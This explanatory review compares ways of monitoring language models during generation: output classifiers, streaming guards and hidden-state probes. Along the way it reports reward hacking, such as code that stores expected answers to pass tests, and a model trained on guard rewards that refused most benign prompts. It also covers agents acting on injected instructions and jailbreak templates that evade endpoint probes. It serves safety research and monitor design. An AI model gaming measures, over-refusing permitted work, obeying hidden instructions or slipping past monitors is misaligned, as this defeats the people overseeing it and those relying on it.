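# Monitoring a language model while it generates, compared with output classifiers and endpoint probes

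## What is being monitored, and what are the three methods?

Monitoring a language model means checking its responses while people are using it, so that someone can step in when a response goes wrong. A response may contain dangerous instructions or false statements, or repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. It may also show reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stated measure while defeating the purpose of the task. Developers train and test models against such failures before release, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work cannot account for every possible prompt. A monitor therefore scores each response during use and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The application that runs the model can then stop the response, replace the rest with safe text, or send the case to a human reviewer.

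Monitors differ in what they read and when they read it, and these two choices are easy to confuse. A monitor can read the text, the model's token probabilities, or its internal activations, and it can do so once or at every generation step.

### One request from prompt to answer

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a safety classifier, gives the example of a user asking how toxic a pesticide is. The question is benign, but several paragraphs in, the answer can turn into a synthesis route. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. Suppose the question is 20 tokens long, the answer is 300 tokens long, and the turn comes at token 180, the onset of the failure.

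The model handles the request in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it processes all 20 prompt tokens in parallel. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, or activation, at that layer and position. One more matrix converts the top layer's hidden state at the last prompt token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities and picks the first token of the answer. In decoding, it runs the new token through the same layers, which gives a new hidden state at every layer and a new probability distribution, and picks the next token. It repeats this until it produces a special end-of-sequence token, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes.

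This produces a lot of data. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in physics questions, centres on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each. In that model, the pesticide request would produce about 9,000 hidden states, or some 32 million numbers, along with a 300-token answer.

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) treats the hidden state, the scores of the answer options and the emitted token as three views of a single event. Each view contains less information than the one before it. The scores are a fixed function of the top hidden state, and the model uses them to pick one token, so a word picked at 51% probability looks the same in the text as one picked at 99%. This loss of information is the basic reason to monitor the hidden state or the scores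 instead of only the text.

### Where each monitor attaches

An output classifier is a separate model or rule that checks the text, usually after the response is complete. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, Qwen3Guard-Gen, which takes the conversation and a written safety policy and labels the response safe, controversial or unsafe. In the pesticide case, it processes all 300 tokens, including the point at token 180 where the response becomes dangerous. But if the application shows text as the model produces it, the user has already read the dangerous part before the classifier labels the response. The operator can hold back the whole response until the check is done, but then the user has to wait.

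A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. An endpoint probe uses the hidden states at one fixed position. "Endpoint" can mean either of two positions, and a result about one does not apply to the other.

A probe at the last prompt token predicts what the model is about to do. The monitor in *Confidence Without Cause* works this way. It reads only the prompt, so its score is ready before the model generates its first token. But the score is a forecast for the prompt as a whole. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers to each prompt and found that between about 3% and 10% of the answers to most kinds of prompt fell into repetition loops, depending on the model. All ten answers to a prompt start from the same hidden state at the last prompt token, so a probe there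 gives them the same score whether or not they loop.

A probe at the last response token classifies what has already happened, since the hidden state there follows everything the model wrote. *ROM* (2026), a system for cutting short needless reasoning, reports a similar use of hidden states. In the model Qwen3-8B, hidden states at the ends of worked solutions distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones, while a classifier that used only the words at those points did little better than chance.

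A process-level monitor updates its score as the model generates the response, using hidden states, token probabilities or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that some models write before their answer. In *AERIC* (2026), the monitor computes a new risk score at each decoding step from the current hidden state and a stored summary of the prompt, without running the base model again. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks probe outputs across the prompt and the chain of thought to forecast the final output. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a single probe trained to assess the user's intent at the end of the question, and safety and factual reliability throughout the answer.

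A monitor that reads the model at every step doesn't necessarily act at every step. The monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) scores every token, then averages the scores and makes one decision per response. There are several other ways to pool token scores, and the choice affects how much a monitor catches and how soon.

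### Text monitors that stream

A streaming text monitor fits none of the three descriptions neatly. It is a separate model that reads the answer's text, like an output classifier, but does so during generation, like a process-level monitor, so it can raise an alarm before the answer is finished. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the counterpart of Qwen3Guard-Gen, is one. Another, built by Lenin and colleagues, gives each response token a probability of being unsafe and raises the alarm when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

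An output classifier also has hidden states of its own, so it can be confused with a probe. The guard of Lenin and colleagues is a language model of 0.8 billion parameters with a classification layer on top. It runs the conversation through its own layers and receives nothing from inside the monitored model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the hidden states of an "observer" model that reads the finished answer along with its source passages. Although this method uses a probe, it counts here as an output classifier because it takes only the finished answer from the monitored model, and it therefore works on models whose internals the operator cannot access. The table below sorts monitors by what they take from the model that writes the answer.

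| What the monitor takes from the generating model | Once | Continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Output classifier, such as Qwen3Guard-Gen; the observer in *Grounding Probes* | Streaming text monitor, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream; a reader of the chain of thought as the model writes it |
| Token probabilities | Uncertainty about the next token at the end of the prompt, a baseline in *Confidence Without Cause* | Lowest token probability in each reasoning step, as Schirmer and colleagues tried |
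| Hidden states | Endpoint probe, at the last prompt token or the last response token | Probe at every token, as in *AERIC* and De Negri and colleagues |

A fair comparison changes either what the monitor reads or when it runs, but not both. For instance, the two versions of Qwen3Guard differ mainly in timing, and the Qwen Team reports only a modest loss of accuracy for the streaming version. Comparing an output classifier with a probe that runs at every token changes both the input and the timing, so if the probe does better, we can't tell which change was responsible.

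### From a score to an alarm

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe had weights w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be about 0.82. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers. Training finds the weights that best separate examples labelled as failures from examples labelled as safe behaviour.

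A monitor flags a response when its score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a monitor scores nine responses. The four failing ones get 0.92, 0.82, 0.61 and 0.30, and the five safe ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Recall is the share of failing responses that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it flags.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
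|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.28 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one failing and one safe response. The failing response scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

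False positives matter more than the small table suggests, because most responses are safe. If 1% of 10,000 responses fail, the middle threshold yields 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. Any operator would want a false-positive rate much lower than 20%, and the AUROC is a poor guide to how the monitor performs at such low rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports on a probe for predicting when an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it was processing. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and so treats the result as under-supported, but two missing cases are unlikely to explain the gap between the high AUROC and the failure to catch any unsafe attempts.

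Each step of a safe response gives a continuous monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Under the rule that Schirmer and colleagues set out, the alarm goes off at the first step where the signal crosses the threshold, and a step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a whole turn of conversation. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per reading becomes 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over ten independent readings, and 64% over twenty. Scores at neighbouring tokens are surely not independent, so the true rate for a response will usually be lower, but it cannot fall below the rate for a single reading. The relevant measure for a continuous monitor is the sequence-level false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that trigger at least one alarm. De Negri and colleagues therefore set their thresholds on whole responses, at the lowest value that keeps this share within a chosen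 limit.

### The case for following the process

A failure may leave evidence during generation that is absent from the finished text and from any single hidden state. If so, a monitor that follows the process could catch failures that the other methods miss, or catch the same failures sooner. Wilhelm and colleagues make this argument about reward hacking, where an answer can look plausible while the model is exploiting the measure used to score it. They see internal monitoring as a complement to judges of the output. The internal signal gives early warning, and the judge checks the answer afterwards. We can't tell from their accuracy figures whether the internal signal catches anything extra, because the ground truth is the verdicts of an output judge, GPT-4o. A hack that the probe caught and the judge missed would count as the probe's mistake.

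A probe that reads a single hidden state can miss signs of harm that were detectable at earlier tokens. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. A probe at the last prompt token missed many of them, but in the misses where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe scored that request's tokens as harmful. This result concerns tokens in the prompt and may not hold for tokens in the answer.

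Once training is over, a model's hidden states are a fixed function of the tokens it has processed. Gao concludes that a good enough reader of the text, given everything the model was given, could in principle do at least as well as any reader of the hidden states, if only by recomputing them. So "absent from the text" can only mean that an actual, affordable text monitor fails to find the evidence, or that the monitor lacks part of the input, such as a concealed chain of thought.

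The advantage of reading hidden states over text depends on which text classifier they are compared with. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether an answer's result would be correct from its first 48 tokens, using only answers that had not yet stated a result. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. A fine-tuned language model reading the same text did better than the word-frequency classifier, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every text classifier.

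Whether a process-level monitor catches more failures and whether it catches them sooner therefore need separate tests. A streaming text monitor can also raise an alarm halfway through a response, so an early alarm alone doesn't show that hidden states help. To show that they add something, a process-level monitor has to flag failures that a capable text reader misses at the same token and the same false-positive rate, and that an endpoint probe misses on the same responses.

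## What do classifiers that read the output catch and miss?

The most common text reader is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge conversations against a written safety policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established the design that later guard models followed. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters on prompts with four parts: numbered categories of forbidden content, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format of the answer. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories on a second line. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so an operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the policy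 and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the policy in its prompt instead of a fixed one.

Current guards still take this form. Qwen3Guard-Gen comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team trained it on 1.19 million labelled examples, compared with about 10,500 for the first Llama Guard. Its verdict on a response gives a safety label, the harm categories, and whether the response is a refusal, each on its own line. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes extracting these fields with a few lines of pattern-matching code. For the pesticide answer, a correct verdict would be "unsafe", a category such as "Violent" (which covers making weapons), and "no" for refusal.

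The "controversial" label is for content that one policy would allow and another would forbid. To find such content, the Qwen Team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two models disagreed. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which counts controversial responses as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe.

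### How accurate are the verdicts?

Guard developers mostly report the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are failures. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), often multiplied by 100. In the earlier example of nine responses, four are failures. The threshold of 0.50 flags four responses, three of which are failures, so precision and recall are both 75% and F1 is 75.

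*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average F1 of 83.9 on seven English benchmarks of responses, compared with 79.9 for the older guard WildGuard and 70.7 for Llama Guard 3. The 83.9 average uses the better of its two modes on each benchmark, but an operator can't know in advance which mode will do better. This hardly matters for responses, where strict mode alone averages 83.6. It matters more for user prompts, where the published average is 90.0 but either mode alone averages about 86.

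A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives a policy and a conversation and gives a verdict without fine-tuning for the task. Small guards have tended to beat large prompted judges on these benchmarks. *SingProbe Technical Report* gives average F1 scores over eight response benchmarks of 78.0 for GPT-5.1, 74.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 86.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode. The gap was smaller in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.5 scored 86.1 and Qwen3Guard 88.5 on five benchmarks. Some of the guards' lead probably comes from differences in policy, because a guard trained on data like the benchmark's defines unsafe content roughly as the benchmark's labellers did, while a prompted model may define it differently.

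Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same guard. The Qwen Team reports an F1 of 70.5 on SafeRLHF for its 8-billion-parameter guard in strict mode. The Sing Team reports 90.4 for the same guard and mode on a benchmark from the same project. The two teams presumably used different samples or labels, but the 20-point gap is larger than almost any difference between current guards.

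### What the method has going for it

An output classifier needs only text, so a company that uses a model through an API can run one and keep it when it switches to another model. A probe has to be fitted to the hidden states of one model, which is why the Sing Team trained separate versions of its probe for 29 base models.

The classifier also classifies the text the user would receive. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and the model declines, a classifier that reads the response can recognise that there is nothing to stop. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful ones that resemble them, Qwen3Guard-Gen found 98% of the refusals, and 88% of the responses it marked as refusals were actual refusals.

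A person can check an output classifier's verdict by reading the flagged response next to the policy. This is an advantage over a number computed from hidden states, though the three-line verdict gives no reasons and doesn't point to the offending passage. The verdict also isn't conclusive, because judges that read the same text can disagree. The Qwen Team had two text judges assess the responses of a model it had trained for safety. WildGuard rated 98.1% of them safe and the much larger Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe, so the judges disagreed on at least one response in nine.

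### Reading the text as it appears

The simplest way to check a response before it ends is to run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the text so far. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, describes this procedure. After each complete sentence, the guard runs once on the prompt and the response so far, and its score determines whether generation stops.

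Resubmitting the whole accumulated response to the guard after each new chunk repeats a lot of work. The Qwen Team tried this with 32-token chunks and found that running time grew much faster than response length. For the 300-token pesticide answer, the guard would make ten passes and process 1,740 response tokens in total, nearly six times the length of the answer. For a 1,200-token answer, it would process about 20 times the length.

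More seriously, guards trained on whole responses often misjudge fragments. Yu and colleagues tested this on StreamSafe, their own set of conversations, in which responses include the model's reasoning. The right-hand column of the table below shows the share of safe responses that each guard flagged at least once when it checked them sentence by sentence.

| Guard | F1 on whole responses | Safe responses flagged during streaming |
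|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 91.8 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 95.8 | 7.4% |

StreamSafe is an extreme case, but the effect also appears elsewhere. On four public benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged between 5% and 20% of safe responses in this way, and GPT-5.5, which did so well on StreamSafe, flagged more than 24% on two of them. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on whole responses and then ran it on growing fragments. It caught 98% of the harmful responses but flagged 37% of the benign ones. A fragment that restates a harmful request before refusing it probably looks much like the start of a harmful answer.

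### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained a monitor to judge incomplete outputs. Their Streaming Content Monitor is a separate Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that gives each token a harm score as the monitored model produces it. This report counts it as a streaming text monitor because it uses its own hidden states, not those of the monitored model. *NExT-Guard* (2026) instead describes it as typically a light probe on hidden states, and Yu and colleagues list it among methods that reuse the monitored model's hidden states.

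Training a model to score tokens requires token labels, so Li and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm. It has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and about 12,800 of the responses are harmful. The responses came from an existing safety dataset and from a Llama model without safety training. A language model labelled every sentence as harmful or benign, and Li and colleagues dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole response. In each harmful sentence, they then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as benign. In "steal the car keys", for example, every word except "the" would count as harmful.

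During training, the monitor has a scorer for each token and another, attached at the last token, for the response as a whole. The loss that training minimises has three parts:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

The constants α and β set the balance between the parts. L_tok penalises wrong token scores and L_hol penalises wrong scores for the whole response. L_logic makes the two kinds of score agree, since a harmful response ought to contain at least one harmful token:

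L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

Here c_hol is the score of the whole response and c_tok is the highest token score in it. If the response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is −log(0.28), or about 1.27. If one token also scores 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Without this penalty, the F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor dropped from 97.9 to 92.5.

After training, Li and colleagues remove the scorer for the whole response. The monitor then stops generation once k tokens, adjacent or not, have scored above the threshold. A larger k means fewer false alarms but more misses. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from 99% to 91%.

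With k tuned on separate data, the three sizes of monitor reached F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5, averaged over the harmful and benign classes. Models of the same sizes that read the whole response scored 95.7, 98.2 and 92.8. The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens.

These are good results, but the test set was labeled by the same automatic method as the training set. When the Sing Team inspected FineHarm by hand, it found "substantial noise" in the token labels. The 18% also doesn't mean that the monitor anticipates harm. A harmful response in FineHarm has about 21 sentences, and nearly half of them are harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. The first 18% is almost four sentences, so it usually contains some harm to detect.

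### Labels from sampled continuations

The Qwen Team labeled tokens differently for Qwen3Guard-Stream. For each point in an unsafe response, they took the text up to that point, called a prefix, and had several language models continue it. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged each completed response. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the end of the prefix became a candidate for where the harm begins. For example, if three of ten continuations of the pesticide answer from token 150 are unsafe, that prefix counts as safe. If nine of ten from token 185 are unsafe, token 185 becomes a candidate.

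The text up to a candidate token can still be harmless, because some models will write harmful text after almost any opening. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged the prefix alone and was told not to guess what came next. The first token that both tests flagged became the boundary, and every token from there on received the response's label, either unsafe or controversial.

The finished monitor is a Qwen3 model with one classifier for prompts and another for response tokens. It processes each token once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the response's length. It raises an alarm when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so a single flagged token can't end a response. On the seven English benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 81.1, nearly three points below Qwen3Guard-Gen. The Qwen Team attributes the gap to the missing context.

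The Qwen Team tested whether the monitor's alarms come in the right place by having people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe responses. In about 86% of them, the monitor's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence. This is weak evidence of precise timing because, as *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out, the marked sentence is the very first one in 91% of these responses. A rule that flagged every response at its first word would therefore score 91%, and false alarms would not lower its score because the set contains no safe responses. The share of unsafe responses missed is more informative. In their own run on the same responses, Kavumba and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter monitor missed 7.9% altogether.

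Kavumba and colleagues also changed the training labels. Their monitor, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harm score of 16 sampled continuations, without the check on whether the prefix is already unsafe. A prefix like "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing harmful yet, but it gets a high score because most of its continuations would. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 responses. Its false-positive rate on the safe responses in XSTest was 4.5%, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.6%, so its lower miss rate doesn't seem to come from flagging more responses overall. We can't tell from this set whether such forecasts stop a response before the harm appears, because nearly all the harm is in the first sentence.

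### Delay, false alarms and cost

If a model writes 40 tokens per second, the pesticide answer takes 7.5 seconds and turns dangerous after 4.5. If the classifier checks only the finished answer, the user either sees three seconds of dangerous text or waits 7.5 seconds to see anything.

Streaming removes most of this delay if the application holds back a little text. In Yu and colleagues' design, the guard checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and users see a sentence only after the guard clears it. The team estimated the delay by replaying responses of about 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at generation speeds up to 160 tokens per second, the same as one check at the end. Without this buffer, a streaming monitor can stop a response partway, but the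 tokens that triggered it are already on the screen.

A buffer also lets the application retry a response. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a system that holds back 40 tokens, discards them if Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm, and lets the model make up to five new attempts. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, this raised the share of Qwen3-4B responses that the judge, Qwen3-235B, rated safe from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

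False alarms remain a problem, and their frequency depends on what users ask. The guard that Yu and colleagues trained on fragments detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. At that rate, if 1% of 10,000 responses are unsafe, the guard would interrupt about 730 safe ones. Most traffic is less borderline than these benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 12.6% of the safe responses in StreamSafe, but only 0.06% when the Sing Team ran it on answers to maths, coding and general questions.

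Operators also still need compute to run a second model. They can use less by choosing a smaller guard, since the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 82.0 and the 8-billion one scores 83.9. Streaming avoids the repeated passes of an ordinary guard, but the monitor still has to process every token of every response and keep pace with the model. Stopping early saves some generation. On StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues saved 164 tokens per unsafe response, but if 1% of responses are unsafe, the average saving is less than two tokens per response.

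### Harm that the text doesn't show

A guard can use only the conversation, the policy, and facts it learned in training, but some of Qwen3Guard's categories depend on other facts. Giving out a home address breaks the policy only if the disclosure is unauthorised, and reproducing part of a novel breaks it only if the copyright holder hasn't given permission. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label helps a little by marking content whose harm depends on context, but the operator still has to find out the context.

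False statements raise the same difficulty. If the pesticide answer says a dangerous dose is harmless, a guard can flag the error only if its own information about the toxicity is correct. In its tests of false answers, the Sing Team used a 397-billion-parameter model to label each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. A monitor in a live application has no reference answer. It can check a response against source documents if there are any, as the observer in *Grounding Probes* does, but an open question may have none. The usual guard benchmarks probably understate this weakness, because their labellers also worked mainly from the prompt and the response. Streaming doesn't help, because a streaming monitor has the same facts and less of the text.

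Responses that game a measure are also hard for a guard to catch, because they can be entirely safe. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Independent judges rated at least 99.7% of the trained model's responses safe, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign prompts, or 64%, even if it refused every harmful one. The guard was right to label refusals safe, but its labels didn't measure whether the model was still useful.

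In this case, the trick was visible in the text. The Qwen Team added a helpfulness score to the reward and a penalty for refusals, which the same guard detected. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of responses safe. But the developers had to know which trick to look for. A program that passes its tests by storing the expected answers contains no refusal and fits none of Qwen3Guard's harm categories. A judge instructed to look for stored answers might catch it if the judge can read the code. A streaming monitor would read the same code earlier, but this would add no new evidence. It is hard to tell how often judges miss such cases from experiments like that of Wilhelm and colleagues, which used the judge's own verdicts as the ground truth.

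## What can a probe at one position catch and miss?

A probe at the last prompt token can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to use this position: the hidden state there summarises the whole prompt without any influence from the response. Excluding the response can also be a weakness, because much of what the model says may be determined only as it writes.

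### Predicting behaviour before the first token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested how much of a response the prompt's hidden states already determine. They had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before it chose an answer. A linear probe on the last prompt token, at layer 18 of 32, predicted which answer the model would choose. One question was whether the bone cells called osteoclasts deposit bone or break it down. The probe makes its prediction before the model starts its explanation, while someone reading the text has to wait for a hint because the opening words fit either option.

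The probe was unreliable on some datasets, so Ashok and May let it abstain when its confidence was low. On separate validation data, they found the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of its predictions were right. When the probe's confidence is below that threshold, the model generates its answer as usual. The 90% accuracy holds only if new prompts resemble the validation prompts.

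On 27 text classification datasets, this system skipped enough explanations to cut the computation used for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. The tests on other behaviours matter more for monitoring. In tests of whether the model would decline to answer, the probe made confident predictions for about 83% of a mix of malicious and benign requests, and for 15% and 44% of the questions in two sets that included unanswerable ones. More than 90% of these predictions were right.

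Other failures were harder to predict. When the model had to answer in JSON, the probe made predictions for little more than 8% of cases on two datasets and for none on a third. It predicted whether the model would be confident in its answer in only about 4% of cases. Most of its predictions were right, but a monitor that abstains this often would miss most failures.

Ashok and May also found that the probe did worse on longer outputs, though the correlation was only −0.06. It failed more clearly at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, where its accuracy was close to chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

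In later experiments with other models, probes did predict errors from the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes on the last few prompt tokens to predict success in maths and programming. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on maths, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words of the question.

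Some of these forecasts come from the question's wording, though. On programming problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91 and the word classifier reached 0.86. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that even the length of a programming prompt predicts above chance whether the model's code will be correct, so the study removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states before fitting a probe. An endpoint probe may be good at detecting hard questions but provide little information about the particular answer to come.

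The forecast can also get worse as the model reasons more. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and then 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present in a form a linear probe can't use. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69.

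A natural explanation is that when a model reasons for longer, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the prompt ends. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* offers some support. In its test on 599 new questions, a classifier that used the hidden state at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.709, and adding hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.758. This modest gain shows that the early reasoning held some information that the classifier couldn't get from the endpoint.

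### Harmful requests in disguise

The main safety worry about an endpoint probe is that a user can reword a harmful request to get past it. Doda tested this with probes modelled on SafeSwitch. In that system, a probe at the last prompt token controls whether a second component activates and makes the model refuse. If the probe misses a harmful request, the second component never runs.

Doda trained the probes on plain harmful requests and benign prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside a jailbreak template, which is text designed to get a model to comply. The probes detected about 95% of the plain requests in all three models. They detected 72.2% of the jailbreak versions in Llama 3.1 8B, 86.9% in Mistral 7B and 63.6% in OLMo 3 7B.

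Lowering the threshold isn't a good solution because the probes already flagged too many harmless prompts, with false-positive rates of 23.0%, 32.5% and 36.0% on the benign prompts in XSTest.

Using a larger probe is one possible remedy, but it had mixed results. Doda's probe first reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to 64, so it can't detect any difference between prompts that doesn't affect those 64 numbers. When Doda increased the width in steps from 64 to 1,024, detection of jailbreaks rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%), and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo.

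To see why the probes missed these prompts, Doda took the average hidden state of the missed jailbreaks and subtracted the average for benign training prompts. This gives a direction d that separates the two groups. The share of d that the probe can use is

visible share = ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²

where P keeps only the part of d that affects the probe's 64 numbers. The visible share was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo. For comparison, a random direction in Llama's hidden states, which have 4,096 numbers each, would have a visible share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction that separates plain harmful requests from benign prompts had a visible share of 9.0% to 12.6%.

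So the missed jailbreaks differ from benign prompts at the last token, but mostly in directions the probe doesn't use. A wider probe can use more directions, but if it is trained only on plain requests, it has no examples from which to learn which directions matter for disguised ones. Training on some disguised requests might help, though Doda did not try this.

The choice of "last" token may also matter. After the user's words, a chat model's prompt usually has a few formatting tokens that mark where the model's turn begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last formatting token. Hidden states at the last request token clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last formatting token clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse.

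The two usually agree, but they differ when the model accepts a harmful request. Its hidden state at the end of the request then resembles those of other harmful requests, while its state at the last formatting token resembles those of harmless requests that the model accepts. A probe at the last formatting token could therefore miss a successful jailbreak. This would fit Doda's results, but Doda did not compare the two positions.

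### Evidence from earlier tokens

Doda could locate the original request in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. At the request's own tokens, the same probes' highest score averaged between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every benign XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score in a benign prompt averaged 0.998, the same as the highest score within the located harmful requests. A high score at the request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm there. Doda had trained the probe only on last tokens, so its scores at other positions may not mean much.

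The next attempt used the whole sequence of hidden states. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as the product of a process that moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical outputs. Doda compressed the hidden state of each token to 64 numbers and fitted two of these models, each with two states. One described plain harmful prompts and the other benign prompts. The score of a new sequence of T tokens is

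s = (1/T) × (log p_harm − log p_benign)

where p_harm and p_benign are the probability densities that the two models assign to the sequence. If a 40-token request has a log density of −3,800 under the harmful model and −3,840 under the benign one, its score is 40/40 = 1. Since the score averages over all tokens, one unusual token is less likely to cause an alarm than it is when the monitor takes the maximum. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

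This method recovered 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the endpoint probe missed in Llama (94.4%), 106 of 118 in Mistral (89.8%) and 310 of 328 in OLMo (94.5%). It also flagged fewer benign XSTest prompts than the endpoint probe, at 9.5% in Llama, 15.0% in Mistral and 6.0% in OLMo, so it doesn't catch more jailbreaks simply by flagging more of everything.

It's less clear what the method detects. The test had no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the template could have triggered some of the alarms, rather than the harmful request. Doda compared the method with the maximum score but not with a simple average, so the order of the tokens may not matter much. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use, and it covers only the prompt.

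### Where in a response is the signal strongest?

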